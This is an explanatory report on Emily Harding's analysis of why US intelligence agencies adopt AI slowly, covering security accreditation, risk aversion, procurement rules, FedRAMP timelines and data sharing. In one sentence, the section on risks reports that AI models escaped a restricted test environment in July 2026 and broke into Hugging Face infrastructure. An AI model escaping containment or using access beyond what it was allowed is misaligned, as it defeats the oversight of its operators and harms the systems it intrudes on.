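# Emily Harding on barriers to AI adoption inside US intelligence agencies

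## Harding's work and the AI assistant she proposed

Emily Harding is a former Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) analyst who directs the Intelligence, National Security, and Technology Program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy research organisation in Washington. She argues that artificial intelligence (AI) technology is mostly ready, and that US intelligence agencies adopt it slowly mainly because of their habits, security reviews and purchasing rules. She made this case most fully between 2022 and 2024. The date of each claim matters because both the AI models and the agencies have changed a good deal since then.

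Her argument draws on her past jobs. According to CSIS's profile, *Emily Harding*, she led CIA analysts through several crises, including the Iraq Group during the Islamic State's attempted takeover. She was director for Iran at the president's National Security Council, then worked on the first presidential transition led by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). As deputy staff director of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, she ran its investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. She used an example from that job at a June 2024 discussion that Pulju (2024) wrote up in *Debating How the IC Should Approach Open Source Intelligence*, recalling a 1,000-page committee report on Russian meddling that drew on a million pages of publicly available material. The profile lists no post in security, contracting or an open-source unit, the offices her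 reforms would change most.

### The agencies and their two networks

The intelligence community (IC) is the group of 18 US government organisations that collect and analyse intelligence, including the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. ODNI, which dates from 2004, coordinates them but has limited power to compel them. In CSIS's *The IC's New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right*, Harding describes this arrangement as a compromise by designers who did not want to duplicate existing bureaucracies or strip the agencies of their powers. A reform that ODNI favours can therefore stall in any of the 18 organisations.

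Harding focuses on the all-source analyst, who combines intercepts, reports from human sources, satellite images and published material into a judgement for policymakers. The most prominent place for such a judgement is the President's Daily Brief. Much of the work comes before any analysis, because the analyst has to find material in different systems and formats and fit it together.

Agencies keep their classified networks (the "high side") separate from their unclassified ones (the "low side") so that people without clearance cannot reach secrets and an intruder in an internet-connected system cannot get into everything else. For example, in a recent case, DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, reported in November that one person familiar with the matter had confirmed the breach and a second had said it had not affected classified systems.

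Because of this separation, software needs a formal security approval before it may run on the high side, and public data has to be copied across before analysts there can use it. The habit of secrecy also affects how agencies share work that is not secret. Harding lists the secure networks, printers, safes and carrying bags that the IC has built to move classified documents, and points out that reports drawn from public information need none of them.

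### What she has written

CSIS had reached much the same diagnosis before Harding published hers. Its Technology and Intelligence Task Force spent a year talking to officials, companies and researchers, and in January 2021 published *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge*, which made more than 100 recommendations. Avril Haines, later Director of National Intelligence, co-chaired the group until July 2020. One of the report's three key findings reads: "The primary obstacle to intelligence innovation is not technology, it is culture." The report also urged agencies to remove barriers to working in cloud, mobile and unclassified settings.

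*The Analytic Edge* (October 2020), an earlier CSIS brief from the same task force, described software that would learn an analyst's interests, then recommend and summarise reports. Its examples were intercepts and reports from human sources, so the software would have had to run on classified networks. Harding instead started with public data on unclassified networks.

She did so in January 2022 in *Move Over JARVIS, Meet OSCAR*, the main source for her views on AI. It draws on her experience as an analyst and on interviews with former senior officials and with intelligence and cloud experts. She also surveyed people from universities, technology companies and government about the barriers. An op-ed in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, summarizes the argument. In May 2022 she discussed it on a podcast run by Janes, a defence intelligence company.

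Harding's next report devotes less space to AI. *Seven Critical Technologies for Winning the Next War* (Harding and Ghoorhoo, 2023) names three "sprint" technologies that deserve heavy government spending, including quantum computing and biotechnology, and four "follow" technologies, including AI. This fits her view that the agencies' problem is adopting AI more than inventing it.

Harding wrote about the agencies again in two texts from 2024. The first, *2024 Priorities for the Intelligence Community*, is a statement to a House Intelligence Committee panel. It is undated, but it looks ahead to 2024 and cites remarks an NSA official made that January. It is less sweeping than the 2022 report. Harding lists AI already at work: the NSA translating more than 90 languages, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency processing data on ships, and the Defense Intelligence Agency building a system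 to sort large datasets. She complains that "real and imagined constraints" still slow the intelligence community down. In the second text, a commentary, she approved of the community's first strategy for open-source intelligence (OSINT), meaning intelligence drawn from publicly or commercially available information. The strategy came out in March 2024, and she particularly liked its advice to try new tools on unclassified systems first.

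Since then she has published little on AI inside the agencies. Harding's September 2025 chapter, *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, comes closest. It explains that the same mass of data that helps analysts also lets rival services unmask officers working under cover, a drawback of the data boom that the OSCAR op-ed leaves out. Her 2026 work has mostly covered other subjects. She testified to Congress in January on US cyber capabilities, and the October report that CSIS's *Intelligence, National Security, and Technology Program* lists under her name advises companies caught up in conflicts.

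### How OSCAR would work

OSCAR, short for open-source, cloud-based, AI-enabled reporting, is a hypothetical assistant. Harding modelled it on JARVIS, the software butler of Marvel's Iron Man.

The first is the growth of open data. An analyst can now find a Russian operative's page on the social network VKontakte and a tourist's photograph that happens to show the operative at a cathedral. Companies such as Planet and Maxar sell satellite coverage that only governments used to have.

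The second is unclassified cloud computing, in which an agency rents storage and processing power from a commercial provider and expands it as needed. The older practice was to move public data onto classified networks. The OSCAR report, quoted in Defense One's *New Report Offers Glimpse Of How AI Will Remake Spywork*, calls this "recreating the internet in a classified environment" and describes it as the IC's biggest self-made problem.

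The third is machine learning, with software that would turn the images, articles and reports into a structured database and sort the entries into categories that the analyst sets or the software identifies.

Of the three, the unclassified cloud matters most to the argument, because without it OSCAR would be another classified software project. Commercial AI tools already run in that cloud, so an agency could use them on public data without first getting each one approved for classified networks.

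On the Janes podcast, Harding described asking an analyst for an item for the President's Daily Brief within two or three hours, and watching the analyst's face go white at the amount of reading. With OSCAR, the public material on the country in question would already be collected and sorted when the request came in. The assistant would pick out the few items that mattered and produce a rough summary. The analyst would then check it, add what the classified reporting showed, and write the judgement. Harding expected the machine to provide only "the bones of the basic information", not insight. She thought products already on sale could get the IC 80 percent of the way. She said one of them could in theory condense two weeks of information into a 20-page paper, letting a newcomer to a subject catch up in half an hour.

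She said this about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most of OSCAR now exists as software. Commercial models in late 2026 routinely search, translate, summarise long documents and draft briefs with citations, and they can run as agents that follow up on what they find. The IC also has a similar tool of its own, OSIRIS, which belongs to the CIA's Open Source Enterprise. It applies generative AI to open-source material and reached initial operation in 2023. At the 2024 discussion, Harding wanted the IC to use such tools more widely.

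OSCAR may be less useful under a two-hour deadline, because models still produce false statements and an analyst in a hurry has little time to catch them. It also doesn't cover the classified half of the reading. In September 2026, the NSA was still describing gains in speed as something to come. Its cybersecurity chief told DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, that work now taking days or weeks would go "much faster".

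Open-source practitioners have a different complaint. In *Debating Open Source*, Favere (2024), who spent 15 years in the CIA's open-source units, writes that few prominent reformers have served as open-source officers and that the public debate skips the questions practitioners fight over. These include how much curation data needs before colleagues can use it, and whether the craft should centre on data analysis or on knowledge of languages, media and history. OSCAR more or less assumes it should centre on data analysis. A model also can't translate a provincial radio broadcast until someone records it. Randy Nixon, who headed the Open Source Enterprise, said at the 2024 discussion that much of the most useful public information is still in print or on radio and television, and that gathering it takes large resources.

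### The 364 hours

The summary of the OSCAR report says that such a tool could save an analyst "as much as 364 hours" a year, "by some estimates". Over a full-time year of 52 40-hour weeks, that is seven hours a week, or 17.5 percent of the analyst's working time.

The number almost certainly comes from the consulting firm Deloitte, whose article on AI and intelligence analysis gives the same 364 hours and "more than 45 working days" in nearly the same words. The sources it cites run to late 2019. Deloitte did not time any analysts using AI. It built a model, in roughly these steps:

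1. Take the list of tasks for intelligence analysts in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Very few analysts had answered the survey behind that list, so Deloitte filled it out with tasks from similar jobs, such as investigative police officer.
2. Divide the tasks between two types of analyst, assign them to stages of intelligence work, and give each a rough level of effort.
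3. Score how easily a machine could do each task. Tasks that call for social skill, creativity or manual dexterity score low.
4. Turn the scores into hours. Tasks that suit automation shrink, and the others may grow as analysts put the freed time into them.

The figure of 364 hours is the top of a modelled range. Its accuracy depends on how well a policeman's task list matches an analyst's, and it assumes that the tools work and that people use them.

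The figure also fits OSCAR badly because Deloitte was estimating the effect of AI on an all-source analyst's whole job, whereas OSCAR would handle only the open-source part. How large that part could be is a matter of opinion. At the 2024 discussion, ODNI's open-source executive, Jason Barrett, said OSINT could meet 60 to 70 percent of US intelligence requirements, and a Defense Intelligence Agency official suggested it might be as much as 80. Both men ran open-source programmes, and a share of requirements is not the same as a share of an analyst's time. Harding's op-ed stretches the claim further by promising hundreds of hours a year "for nearly every IC employee", although Deloitte's model covers only analysts and not the case officers, engineers and support staff who also work for the IC.

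On the other hand, the estimate may be too low because of its age. To show what machines could not do, the Deloitte article quotes the MIT professor Thomas Malone saying that a five-year-old holds a more sensible conversation than any computer program. That example is now out of date, and a model built on today's systems would probably classify more of the job as automatable. But Deloitte also warned that AI could take up more time than it saves, because someone has to maintain the tools and keep checking their output, especially when foreign services are trying to fool them. It cited electronic health records, which were supposed to lighten doctors' workloads but increased the time they spent documenting visits. Seven hours a week is a believable estimate of the time AI could save, but it was not measured, so an agency would need to run its own trial before using the figure to justify a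 purchase.

### Who paid for the report

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, funded the OSCAR report. One of the contributors, Sean Roche, worked there after a long career in the IC. CSIS discloses the funding on the summary page, and Harding named Roche's employer on the Janes podcast while citing one of his arguments for trusting the cloud. But the report recommends moving agencies' work onto commercial cloud, sending security officers on short tours with cloud providers, and giving ODNI broader authority to buy cloud and machine learning products, which AWS sells.

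None of this makes the argument wrong. Roche held his opinion before he took the job, since Edwards (2018) reported in *CIA's Sean Roche* that he made the security case for cloud while still at the CIA. The 2021 task force also blamed culture, and AWS was not one of its four sponsors. But this support is weaker than it looks, because the sponsors included the government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton and AWS was one of the firms that briefed the group.

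The funding matters more for Harding's comparisons between commercial cloud and the agencies' own systems than for her claims about deadlines and security approvals. An analyst has the same two-hour deadline whoever pays for the report, and anyone can check how long a security approval takes. But Harding also argues that unclassified cloud can be more secure than a classified network because more people are watching it for intrusions. A cloud company would benefit from that conclusion, so an agency should want evidence for it from someone who does not sell cloud.

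## Why security officers and analysts resist new tools

People who complain that "security" or "culture" keeps AI out of the intelligence agencies are usually talking about several obstacles at once. Anyone can use a language model at home to summarise reports, but bringing one onto classified networks means dealing with classification rules, system accreditation, cautious individual officers and busy analysts who are indifferent to it. Fixing one of these problems can leave the others in place.

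### Four obstacles to one summariser

Classification rules determine who may see a piece of information, regardless of the software used. A summariser on the low side can therefore never process an intercept, so an analyst who wants one summary of everything the agency knows about a country needs the tool on the high side. Reese (2024), in *Open-Source Intelligence and the Challenges of Overclassification*, describes officials wrongly classifying even open-source information, or marking it NOFORN, which bars sharing it with foreigners. Once an official classifies a digest of newspaper articles, the low-side summariser can't process it either, however thoroughly the tool has been tested for security.

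Security accreditation is the approval process for the system itself, and it ends in what officials often call an "authority to operate". In her op-ed for The Cipher Brief, Harding called the route to the high side a "molasses-soaked obstacle course". A supplier may have to go through the process more than once. A co-host of the Janes podcast, who had worked at the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that accreditation rules differ across the community and that ODNI was the body to standardise them. By March 2026 ODNI was setting up a shared repository of authorisations, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026). The repository could let the CIA reuse the NSA's paperwork on the summariser if the CIA trusts the NSA's reviewers.

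Accreditation rules leave room for judgement, so decisions depend heavily on who applies them. Under the same policy, a reviewer who understands language models might approve the summariser with conditions, while another might keep asking for more evidence. The co-host thought this was the biggest hurdle, though he said it was unfair to blame security officers for following the policies they had.

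Even if the summariser is approved, an analyst still has to learn it, probably in a week with several deadlines. Harding says people in government are trying to "answer the mail and answer it today". They have no time to experiment, so they don't ask for new tools, and without those requests their managers have little reason to fight for a change in policy. The OSCAR report, as cited by Favere, describes all-source analysts' likely unwillingness to adopt AI tools for open-source research as a critical barrier.

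Some of this reluctance comes from habit and status. The podcast's host, Harry Kemsley, said that agencies had trained analysts to believe that only classified material is usable. His co-host blamed a "frozen middle" of experienced people who are very good at their jobs and see no reason to do them differently. But some of the reluctance is justified. Kemsley recalled many technologies that had delivered far less than he had been promised, and Favere thinks AI-enabled open-source work deserves "healthy skepticism" because few people really understand the technology.

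Despite these obstacles, Anthropic has put frontier models on classified government networks, and a $200 million Defense Department contract formalized its position there in July 2025, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. Use by every analyst would still require each agency to approve the tool and each analyst to want it.

### The expert survey

In her survey for the OSCAR report, Harding asked experts which problem was at the core of slow adoption. Most picked the last option, which she paraphrased on the podcast as "an amorphous culture problem" that none of the other answers captured on its own.

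She called offering that option a "key mistake", and she was right, because a respondent could choose it either to blame accreditation and purchasing equally or for lack of a firm opinion. Asking people to rank the barriers, or to divide 100 points among them, would have revealed more.

Harding did not say on the podcast how many people answered her survey, and she chose whom to invite. Some respondents came from technology companies, which have their own reasons to blame the customer. At most, the survey suggests that these experts doubted any single barrier explained the delay. It can't show that culture matters more than accreditation, or that either matters more than the quality of the tools.

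The survey result led Harding to explain what she meant by culture. She divided it into demand from the people doing the work and the policies that obstruct that demand. This division is more useful than the survey itself, because an agency can count requests for a tool and rewrite a policy. But it is Harding's interpretation, and the respondents didn't vote for it. Better support for the general diagnosis comes from a CIA official who, in January 2026, also put culture and talent ahead of technology.

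### Why "no" is the safe answer

Harding's argument about risk is the part of her case that applies most directly to security officers. She made it on the podcast and again in her 2024 statement to the House Intelligence Committee, and it has four steps:

1. A security officer takes the blame if a new tool lets in a foreign spy service, but not if a refusal costs analysts hundreds of hours.
2. Refusal is therefore the safe answer for the officer, whatever the merits of the tool.
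3. An officer who always refuses blocks the helpful tools along with the harmful ones.
4. So an agency needs someone senior enough to weigh the risk against the mission and overrule the refusal.

Harding bases her claim about blame on experience and has no promotion records to support it. She said on the podcast that nobody in security "ever got promoted" for taking a big risk. The claim is still plausible, because if an analyst misses a warning for lack of a tool, the analyst and the agency's leaders have to explain themselves, while the officer who rejected the tool a year earlier probably does not. Harding is careful to say that these officers are professionals acting with the best intentions, and that she objects to what their job rewards.

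The third step is true, but it doesn't show that refusing is a mistake. An agency might consider 100 tools, of which 99 would each bring one unit of benefit and one would cause a breach. Approving them all would leave the agency 49 units better off if the breach did 50 units of harm, but 401 units worse off if it did 500, and then it would be better to refuse all 100. Whether refusing is a mistake therefore depends on how bad the worst case is, and in intelligence work it can include the death of a source.

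Harding writes that extreme risk aversion is "likely more dangerous" than accepting some risk in testing AI. An intelligence officer at US Indo-Pacific Command also said that failing to adopt AI carries more risk than adopting it, speaking at the *AI+Intelligence Summit* run by SCSP, a Washington policy group. These are judgements by people who want the tools, and Harding estimates neither risk. Her stronger argument is that the intelligence community already accepts danger elsewhere. It sends officers into harm's way and breaks into foreign networks knowing that someone may notice, yet it becomes cautious about procurement and analysis. It should be able to weigh the risks of a summarising tool too.

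### Appeals, failures and tours with cloud companies

Her main remedy, which follows from the fourth step, is for every agency to have a process for weighing risk against reward, with appeals ending at the deputy director, or the deputy secretary where the agency sits in a department. That rank makes sense because a deputy director answers for missed warnings as well as for breaches, so refusal isn't automatically the safe choice. Approval from that level also lets the people below go ahead without fearing blame for what Harding calls "an amorphous potential problem".

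A deputy director hearing appeals would depend on the same security staff for the technical facts, and could not hear a case about every small piece of software. A more serious problem is that a reviewer can keep asking for more documents without ever refusing, which leaves nothing to appeal. Harding's remedy would work better with a deadline after which a delay counts as a refusal.

She also wants leaders to say openly that they expect failures. On the podcast she suggested that an agency's leaders might tell staff, "If 20% of your projects aren't failing, then you're not trying hard enough." The figure is only an illustration, and the right rate depends on what counts as failure. An agency can tolerate analysts abandoning a fifth of its projects, which wastes some money, but not a fifth of them causing leaks, because a summariser that leaks a source's name could get someone killed. Harding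 also suggested that leaders say they know about a security risk and want the work to go ahead anyway. That message would therefore need limits on which risks it covers.

Harding proposed that security officers do a short tour with a cloud provider. She called this "demystification", since people tend to refuse what they don't understand. She explained the aim with a comparison from Sean Roche, the Amazon Web Services employee who contributed to the OSCAR report. People will get into a friend's Cessna because they know the pilot, and they will board a Boeing 737 flown by a stranger because they trust the training and the equipment.

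But air passengers can trust strangers partly because investigators publish what they learn from crashes. Harding offers no similar record comparing breaches of commercial clouds with breaches of classified networks. An officer on a tour would learn how the provider's controls work, but not how often they fail. Kemsley raised the possibility of instead having the provider's security staff sit beside the agency's.

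### What could go wrong

Harding gives her fullest answer to the objection that searches reveal priorities. If thousands of analysts search public data through a commercial service, a foreign government watching the traffic may work out what the United States wants to know. She replied on the podcast that some priorities are too obvious to hide, and that agencies can disguise their queries. Her reply works well for a question about the Russian army in Ukraine, but less well for one about an obscure shipping company that an agency has only just begun to suspect. Language models make the problem worse because an analyst who wants a good summary will often explain what it is for, which reveals much more than a search term does.

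Harding says less about poisoned data and biased algorithms. In her 2024 statement she names both and says the IC cannot let them warp its collection and analysis, but her only answer is that some risk in testing is acceptable. Falsehoods are easy to plant in public data, since anyone can publish it. A summariser could then repeat a falsehood in fluent prose, and an analyst who saw it in several summaries might mistake the repetition for corroboration. The obvious safeguard is to link every sentence in a summary to its source, so that the analyst can check where a claim began.

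Newer systems can also act on what they read, and an incident in July 2026 strengthened the case for caution. AI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into parts of the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026).

### Testing on the low side first

Harding's best answer to these worries is her recommendation that agencies first try AI tools on unclassified systems with open-source material, where mistakes do less harm. Tools that prove useful would then go through the full vetting for classified systems, so security officers wouldn't have to waive any requirements. This approach also addresses weak demand, because analysts who have used a good summariser on public reports will want it for classified ones.

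In her 2024 statement, Harding also proposes a way to keep recruits who are waiting for a security clearance. They can wait months without a salary, and some take other jobs and never come back. She would let anyone with a conditional offer start at once in an open-source programme, learning basic data science and research methods. Those who got their clearance would take these skills to the classified side. She hopes this would also make the workforce more diverse, since not everyone can afford the wait. She does not explain what would happen to recruits who fail the clearance after months of seeing which public questions the agency asks, although the agency could limit them to topics that reveal little.

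An agency considering high-side use would learn from a low-side trial whether the tool's summaries of public documents are accurate, how often analysts open it after the first week, and perhaps how much time they save. Poor results would be a good reason to stop early.

Good test results on an unclassified network may not carry over to a classified one. In ClearanceJobs' *What AI Looks Like Inside the CIA* (2026), two CIA officials warned suppliers not to assume that a product that works on the unclassified "low side" will move to the classified "high side". They first ask whether it runs in a classified environment with no internet connection. A summariser that sends each request to its maker's servers would not work there. One that runs locally may have to use an older model, so the agency would get a different product from the one it tested.

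The data also differs, because every user on the low side can read every document, while two analysts on the high side may have access to different reports. A summary that draws on all the reports could show one analyst something only the other is allowed to see, and a trial on newspaper articles would never reveal that fault. The Cipher Brief's *Before the IC Trusts AI, It Needs to Prove It Can Assure* similarly says that a policy and a pilot may be enough for low-risk office tasks but not for AI connected to sensitive data, classified environments or decisions. A low-side trial is therefore a good way to screen out weak products, but the agency needs another trial on the high side, with access rules and realistic reports, before it relies on the strong ones.

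Unclassified networks also carry risks, as the breach of an unclassified CIA and ODNI system reported in November 2026 showed. An intruder who reached a summariser's logs on such a network could learn what analysts had been asking.

### Is 18 months still fast for FedRAMP?

Low-side trials also depend on approvals such as FedRAMP's, the federal programme that checks the security of commercial cloud services before agencies may use them. Harding called it "a whole hideous process" on the 2022 podcast, and said that getting through it in 18 months was extremely fast.

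The programme's later account mostly supports her complaint. FedRAMP (2025) admitted that it had been "operating in crisis" in October 2024, when final authorisations took more than a year and sometimes nearly two. Only a little over 350 cloud services had completed the process in 13 years. By those figures, the 18 months that Harding called extremely rapid would have been ordinary or slow, so she probably exaggerated. She may also have been counting the months a company spends preparing before it applies.

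The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, announced in August 2025 that it had cut authorisation times from an average of over a year to about five weeks (GSA, 2025). That figure is not comparable with Harding's 18 months. A FedRAMP post from July 2025 gives a typical time of under five weeks for the programme's own review of services that an agency has already authorised. The company's preparation and the agency's assessment come earlier and can take much longer.

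FedRAMP has also built a faster route, called 20x, which replaces much of the written description of a product's security with measurable indicators and automated checks. In August 2025 GSA gave priority to AI services that could meet the pilot's requirements within two months. Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that by November 2026 OpenAI's ChatGPT held a pilot certification at Class C, roughly the old "moderate" level, and Perplexity had become the first company with a full one. Nearly 100 more products had started the process. But the first full certification of any kind came more than 17 months after FedRAMP announced the route, and no product had yet earned Class D, the highest level. FedRAMP didn't publish proposed requirements for a Class D pilot until October 2026. Will gives the number of products but not how long each company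 took from first preparations to approval, so it is unclear whether that time has fallen as far as the review time.

This progress helps the agencies with only part of the problem, because FedRAMP covers cloud services that handle unclassified information. A certificate makes it easier to run OSCAR on public data, but the summariser still needs separate approval for classified networks. Harding's 18-month figure no longer describes FedRAMP's review, and it never measured how long classified accreditation takes.

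### Corin Stone's version of the problem

Corin Stone, a former ODNI official, reached a similar diagnosis in 2021, before Harding published hers. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Intelligence Community*, a Just Security series on the barriers to AI, Stone explained why attitudes to risk differ within the same organisation. Officers in the field learn to manage risk because they can't avoid it. People in budget, contracting and other support offices believe they can avoid it, and since nobody forces them to innovate, the easiest way to do so is not to innovate. Stone calls herself "a life-long enabler", the community's term for someone in those offices. Her agreement with Harding is more valuable because Harding's own career was in analysis and oversight.

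Harding and Stone also agree on what leaders should do. Stone wants leaders to publicly state acceptable risks and expected failure rates, and to stand by innovators when projects go wrong. But Stone separates small failures that teach an agency something from large ones that do lasting damage, and Harding's 20 percent figure does not.

Stone looks further than Harding for the source of the blame. Stone's Just Security article on risk lists congressional hearings, inspector general reports, poor performance evaluations and even personal liability. It quotes a House Intelligence subcommittee's admission that failed programmes often meet "harsh penalties and very public rebukes from Congress". If that is right, an appeal to the deputy director would only pass the fear of blame to the deputy director, who may have to testify. Stone therefore wants Congress to comment on the rules for taking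 risks while the agencies are still writing them. Harding comes close to this when she tells the House committee that the IC and its overseers should be explicit about the risks they accept.

Harding and Stone differ most in their remedies. Harding relies on a senior person, while Stone proposes a method that all 18 organisations would share and adapt. In outline, an agency applying Stone's method to the summariser would rate how likely a failure is, such as a foreign service tampering with the model, and how much damage it would do. It would then add safeguards, perhaps by confining the tool to one section of the network, and rate the risk again. It would compare the result with the level of risk it has decided to tolerate. Finally, it would ask what it would lose by doing nothing.

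That last question addresses the imbalance in Harding's first step, because answering it means considering the lost benefit alongside the possible breach. Stone would also have a council of senior leaders from different fields in each agency decide which projects need a full assessment, so that small tools would not all have to wait for the deputy director. Stone concedes that the ratings would still be partly guesswork. A council can also delay a decision as easily as a security office can, whereas Harding's deputy director could approve a tool in an afternoon. The two ideas fit together well enough, since agencies could use the shared method for most tools and the appeal for disputes it doesn't settle.

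Both depend on leaders who stay interested. Stone writes that the Director of National Intelligence made innovation a top priority in 2018 and created an office for it. The office never had enough resources for its work on culture, new leaders gave it less support, and ODNI had disbanded it by 2021. A security officer who remembers this has good reason to wonder whether the next director will honour a promise to tolerate failure.

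## How agencies buy software, share data and work with AI companies

Even if security officers would approve a tool, its maker still has to win a government contract. On the Janes podcast in 2022, Harding said that every company she had talked to about tools like OSCAR named the "ridiculous hoops" of contracting as its main obstacle. Sellers often complain about contracting, but Stone makes much the same complaint from the government side in *AI and the IC*, after three years as executive director of the NSA.

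### Thirty features or one capability

A large purchase usually starts with a request for proposals, in which an agency states what it wants and invites companies to bid. Harding told the House Intelligence Committee that an agency might list 30 features it wants in the software, when it could instead describe the capability it needs and let bidders work out how to provide it.

The long list of required features can exclude useful products when the agency compares bids. Suppose a news summariser already on sale has 24 of the 30 features. Analysts might be happy with it, but it can't win because it doesn't meet the specification. The company can spend perhaps millions of dollars adding six features that its other customers don't want, and may still lose the contract. Or it can decide not to bid, leaving the contract to companies that specialise in building to government lists. Small companies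 have the most difficulty because, as Harding and Ghoorhoo point out, complicated rules also govern who may compete, and a start-up can't afford the lawyers to work through them.

Harding says agencies should first look for an "80 percent solution", an off-the-shelf product that meets most of their requirements without costly tailoring. She told the committee that software to help officers with physical impairments already exists on unclassified systems, and that an agency could buy it with few adjustments. But software that tracks officers' cover identities and makes sure their pay matches their cover has no commercial equivalent. An 80 percent solution there could expose an officer, so the agency has to pay for software that meets every requirement.

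Most purchases fall in between. Harding and Ghoorhoo suggest treating the 80 and 100 percent solutions as two requirements and buying them separately, so that the most demanding user doesn't set the specification for everyone. Their example is batteries, where commercial products suit most military users and only a few, such as special forces on stealthy missions, need something better.

The 80 percent rule is weak because it treats all features as equal. The summariser's six missing features might be export formats nobody uses, or one might be the control that stops analysts from opening reports they have no right to see. Harding tells Congress to ask what an agency gives up with the missing 20 percent and whether the mission would suffer, but the people who know the work have to answer that, preferably after a trial. An agency that learns after signing that it needs a missing feature may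 end up paying for the tailoring it had hoped to avoid, with no rival bidder to keep the price down.

### Five purchasing reforms

In her op-ed for The Cipher Brief, Harding proposes five changes, each aimed at a different fault:

1. Agencies would move from statements of work, which prescribe the supplier's tasks, to statements of objectives, which give the result wanted and leave the method to the supplier. This deals with the 30-feature list.
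2. The IC and Congress would carry out a zero-based review of software purchasing, in which every step has to justify its existence from scratch. This deals with procedures that survive only because nobody has removed them.
3. An agency that wanted to build its own software would have to prove that its version was "obviously better" than commercial products on performance, cost, efficiency and security. Harding thinks agencies distrust whatever they didn't build.
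4. Analysts, operators and support staff would take part in purchasing decisions, so that agencies stop buying tools that don't fit the work.
5. Purchasing officers would retrain, because many don't know how fast the market for new technology moves or how to write a flexible contract for it.

The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (2017), an association whose members include contractors, was already urging agencies to use statements of objectives five years earlier. They have probably spread slowly because a statement of work is much easier to enforce. Anyone can check whether 30 features are present. If the objective is to halve the time an analyst needs to prepare a brief, the purchasing officer has to compare different methods and later decide whether the supplier succeeded. Stone, who also favours statements of objectives, warns in Just Security that they need knowledgeable officers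 to set milestones and control costs. Agencies would therefore have to retrain their officers before relying on them.

In 2023, Harding and Ghoorhoo set a target for the zero-based review of cutting the number of steps by 75 percent. They don't base it on a count of the steps or on how long each one takes. If two steps out of 20 cause most of the delay, an agency could drop 15 others and save very little time. A target in days would be better. Some steps also guard against fraud or waste, so reviewers should check what each one prevents as well as how long it takes.

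The rule on in-house software favors buying over building because it requires builders, but not buyers, to justify their choice. Amazon Web Services, which paid for the OSCAR report, would benefit from that. A fairer rule would require both to show the full cost over several years, including the cost of leaving the supplier.

In the 2023 report, Harding and Ghoorhoo write that contracting officers can be personally liable for their contracts, which they call a huge obstacle to taking risks. Harding makes a similar argument about blame and security officers. Harding and Ghoorhoo want government lawyers to find other protections against corruption. They would also retrain the lawyers who oversee purchasing, and encourage them and contracting officers to use flexible contracts the law already allows, such as those that fix the terms in advance and let an agency order as much as it needs later.

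They also note that officials find ways around the rules in a crisis, such as when getting weapons to Ukraine: "where there is a will, there is a waiver." If so, some of the delay comes from officials who don't use the freedom they have. Stone agrees that existing rules are more flexible than people think, and says too few officers know how to use them.

### Budgets fixed years in advance

Better contracts won't help much if agencies get the money late or can't spend it on what they need. Stone explains that the IC plans its spending on a three-year cycle and has to set its requirements at the start. An agency that specified an AI tool in early 2022 for delivery in 2025 would have set its requirements before ChatGPT existed. The budget also funds research, procurement and maintenance separately, and agencies can't easily move money between them, although an AI product may need all three in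 the same month. Most of the money expires at the end of the fiscal year, so a project that waits for a better model can lose its funding.

Stone thinks these rules serve a good purpose, protecting taxpayers, and work well enough for satellites and aircraft, whose requirements change slowly. For AI, Stone wants Congress to provide funds that don't expire and a single budget line for software that covers every stage of its life. Stone also asked for the IC to have two purchasing powers. Other Transaction Authority lets an agency make certain agreements outside the standard procurement laws. A Commercial Solutions Opening lets it describe a broad problem, invite any solution, and award fixed-price contracts of up to $100 million.

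Stone's most useful observation is that agencies judge their purchasing officers mainly by how much money they commit before the year ends. An officer can therefore do well by signing a contract for software nobody uses. Stone would bring these officers into projects early and judge them partly on results. This complements Harding's plan to involve users in purchasing, and would give the officers she wants to retrain a reason to apply what they learn.

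Harding and Ghoorhoo ask Congress for multiyear funding, but mainly for slow projects such as quantum computing. Slow budgeting also affects AI projects. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), the budget process starts a year and a half before the fiscal year does, so a pilot may be obsolete before an agency can expand it.

### Why government should follow industry on AI

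Harding and Ghoorhoo reserve a government "sprint" for technologies that meet at least one of three conditions: the need is urgent, the research takes a long time, or the first country to succeed gains a large advantage and the United States risks falling behind. They put AI among the "follow" technologies because private investment was already strong and many companies were designing products for both commercial and government customers, though AI arguably meets the first and third conditions for a sprint. At the report's launch, transcribed in CSIS's *Report Launch*, Harding said the government needed "the humility to let the private sector lead". Two of the four panellists worked for Anduril and Palantir, which sell technology to the government.

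The government would still have plenty to do as a follower. Each agency would publish the uses it has in mind for AI, write a plan for adopting it, and put someone in charge who answers to the agency's leaders. The government would set high security standards for AI systems and test the systems before using them on national security missions. The intelligence community would update Intelligence Community Directive 203, its standards for analysis, to cover AI.

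Harding and Ghoorhoo also want the government to make small purchases that show companies there is demand, such as a proof of concept or a limited run of equipment. A government investment of this kind helped a battery start-up attract private capital, but AI companies need this encouragement much less.

The decision to follow commercial laboratories has mostly proved right. In 2023 one of the report's interviewees thought AI was ready to analyse data but lacked the advanced reasoning it would need in the field, and the report recommended funding research on the problem. Commercial laboratories have since made most of the progress on reasoning, and the government could not have kept up with them by building its own models. But an agency that follows them must be able to tell a good product from a bad one, and it depends on companies whose interests may differ from its own.

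### Data that agencies can't easily share

An AI tool is also limited by the data it can reach. In her 2024 commentary for CSIS, Harding gives several reasons agencies end up with data silos, which are collections that other agencies can't find or use. The 18 members of the intelligence community often pursue related goals, so two of them may pay for the same commercial dataset without knowing it. A shared catalogue would prevent some of these duplicate purchases.

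Even with a catalogue, one agency may not be allowed to use what another has bought. Each has its own legal authorities, and the IC applies its "need to know" habit even to public data. Contractors add a technical barrier because each organises data in its own way, sometimes in a proprietary system incompatible with the others. Harding calls putting data into a common structure boring, expensive and necessary, and thinks Congress should examine the costs carefully and then pay them. Language models have probably made the conversion cheaper since she wrote, but they don't remove the legal limits on sharing.

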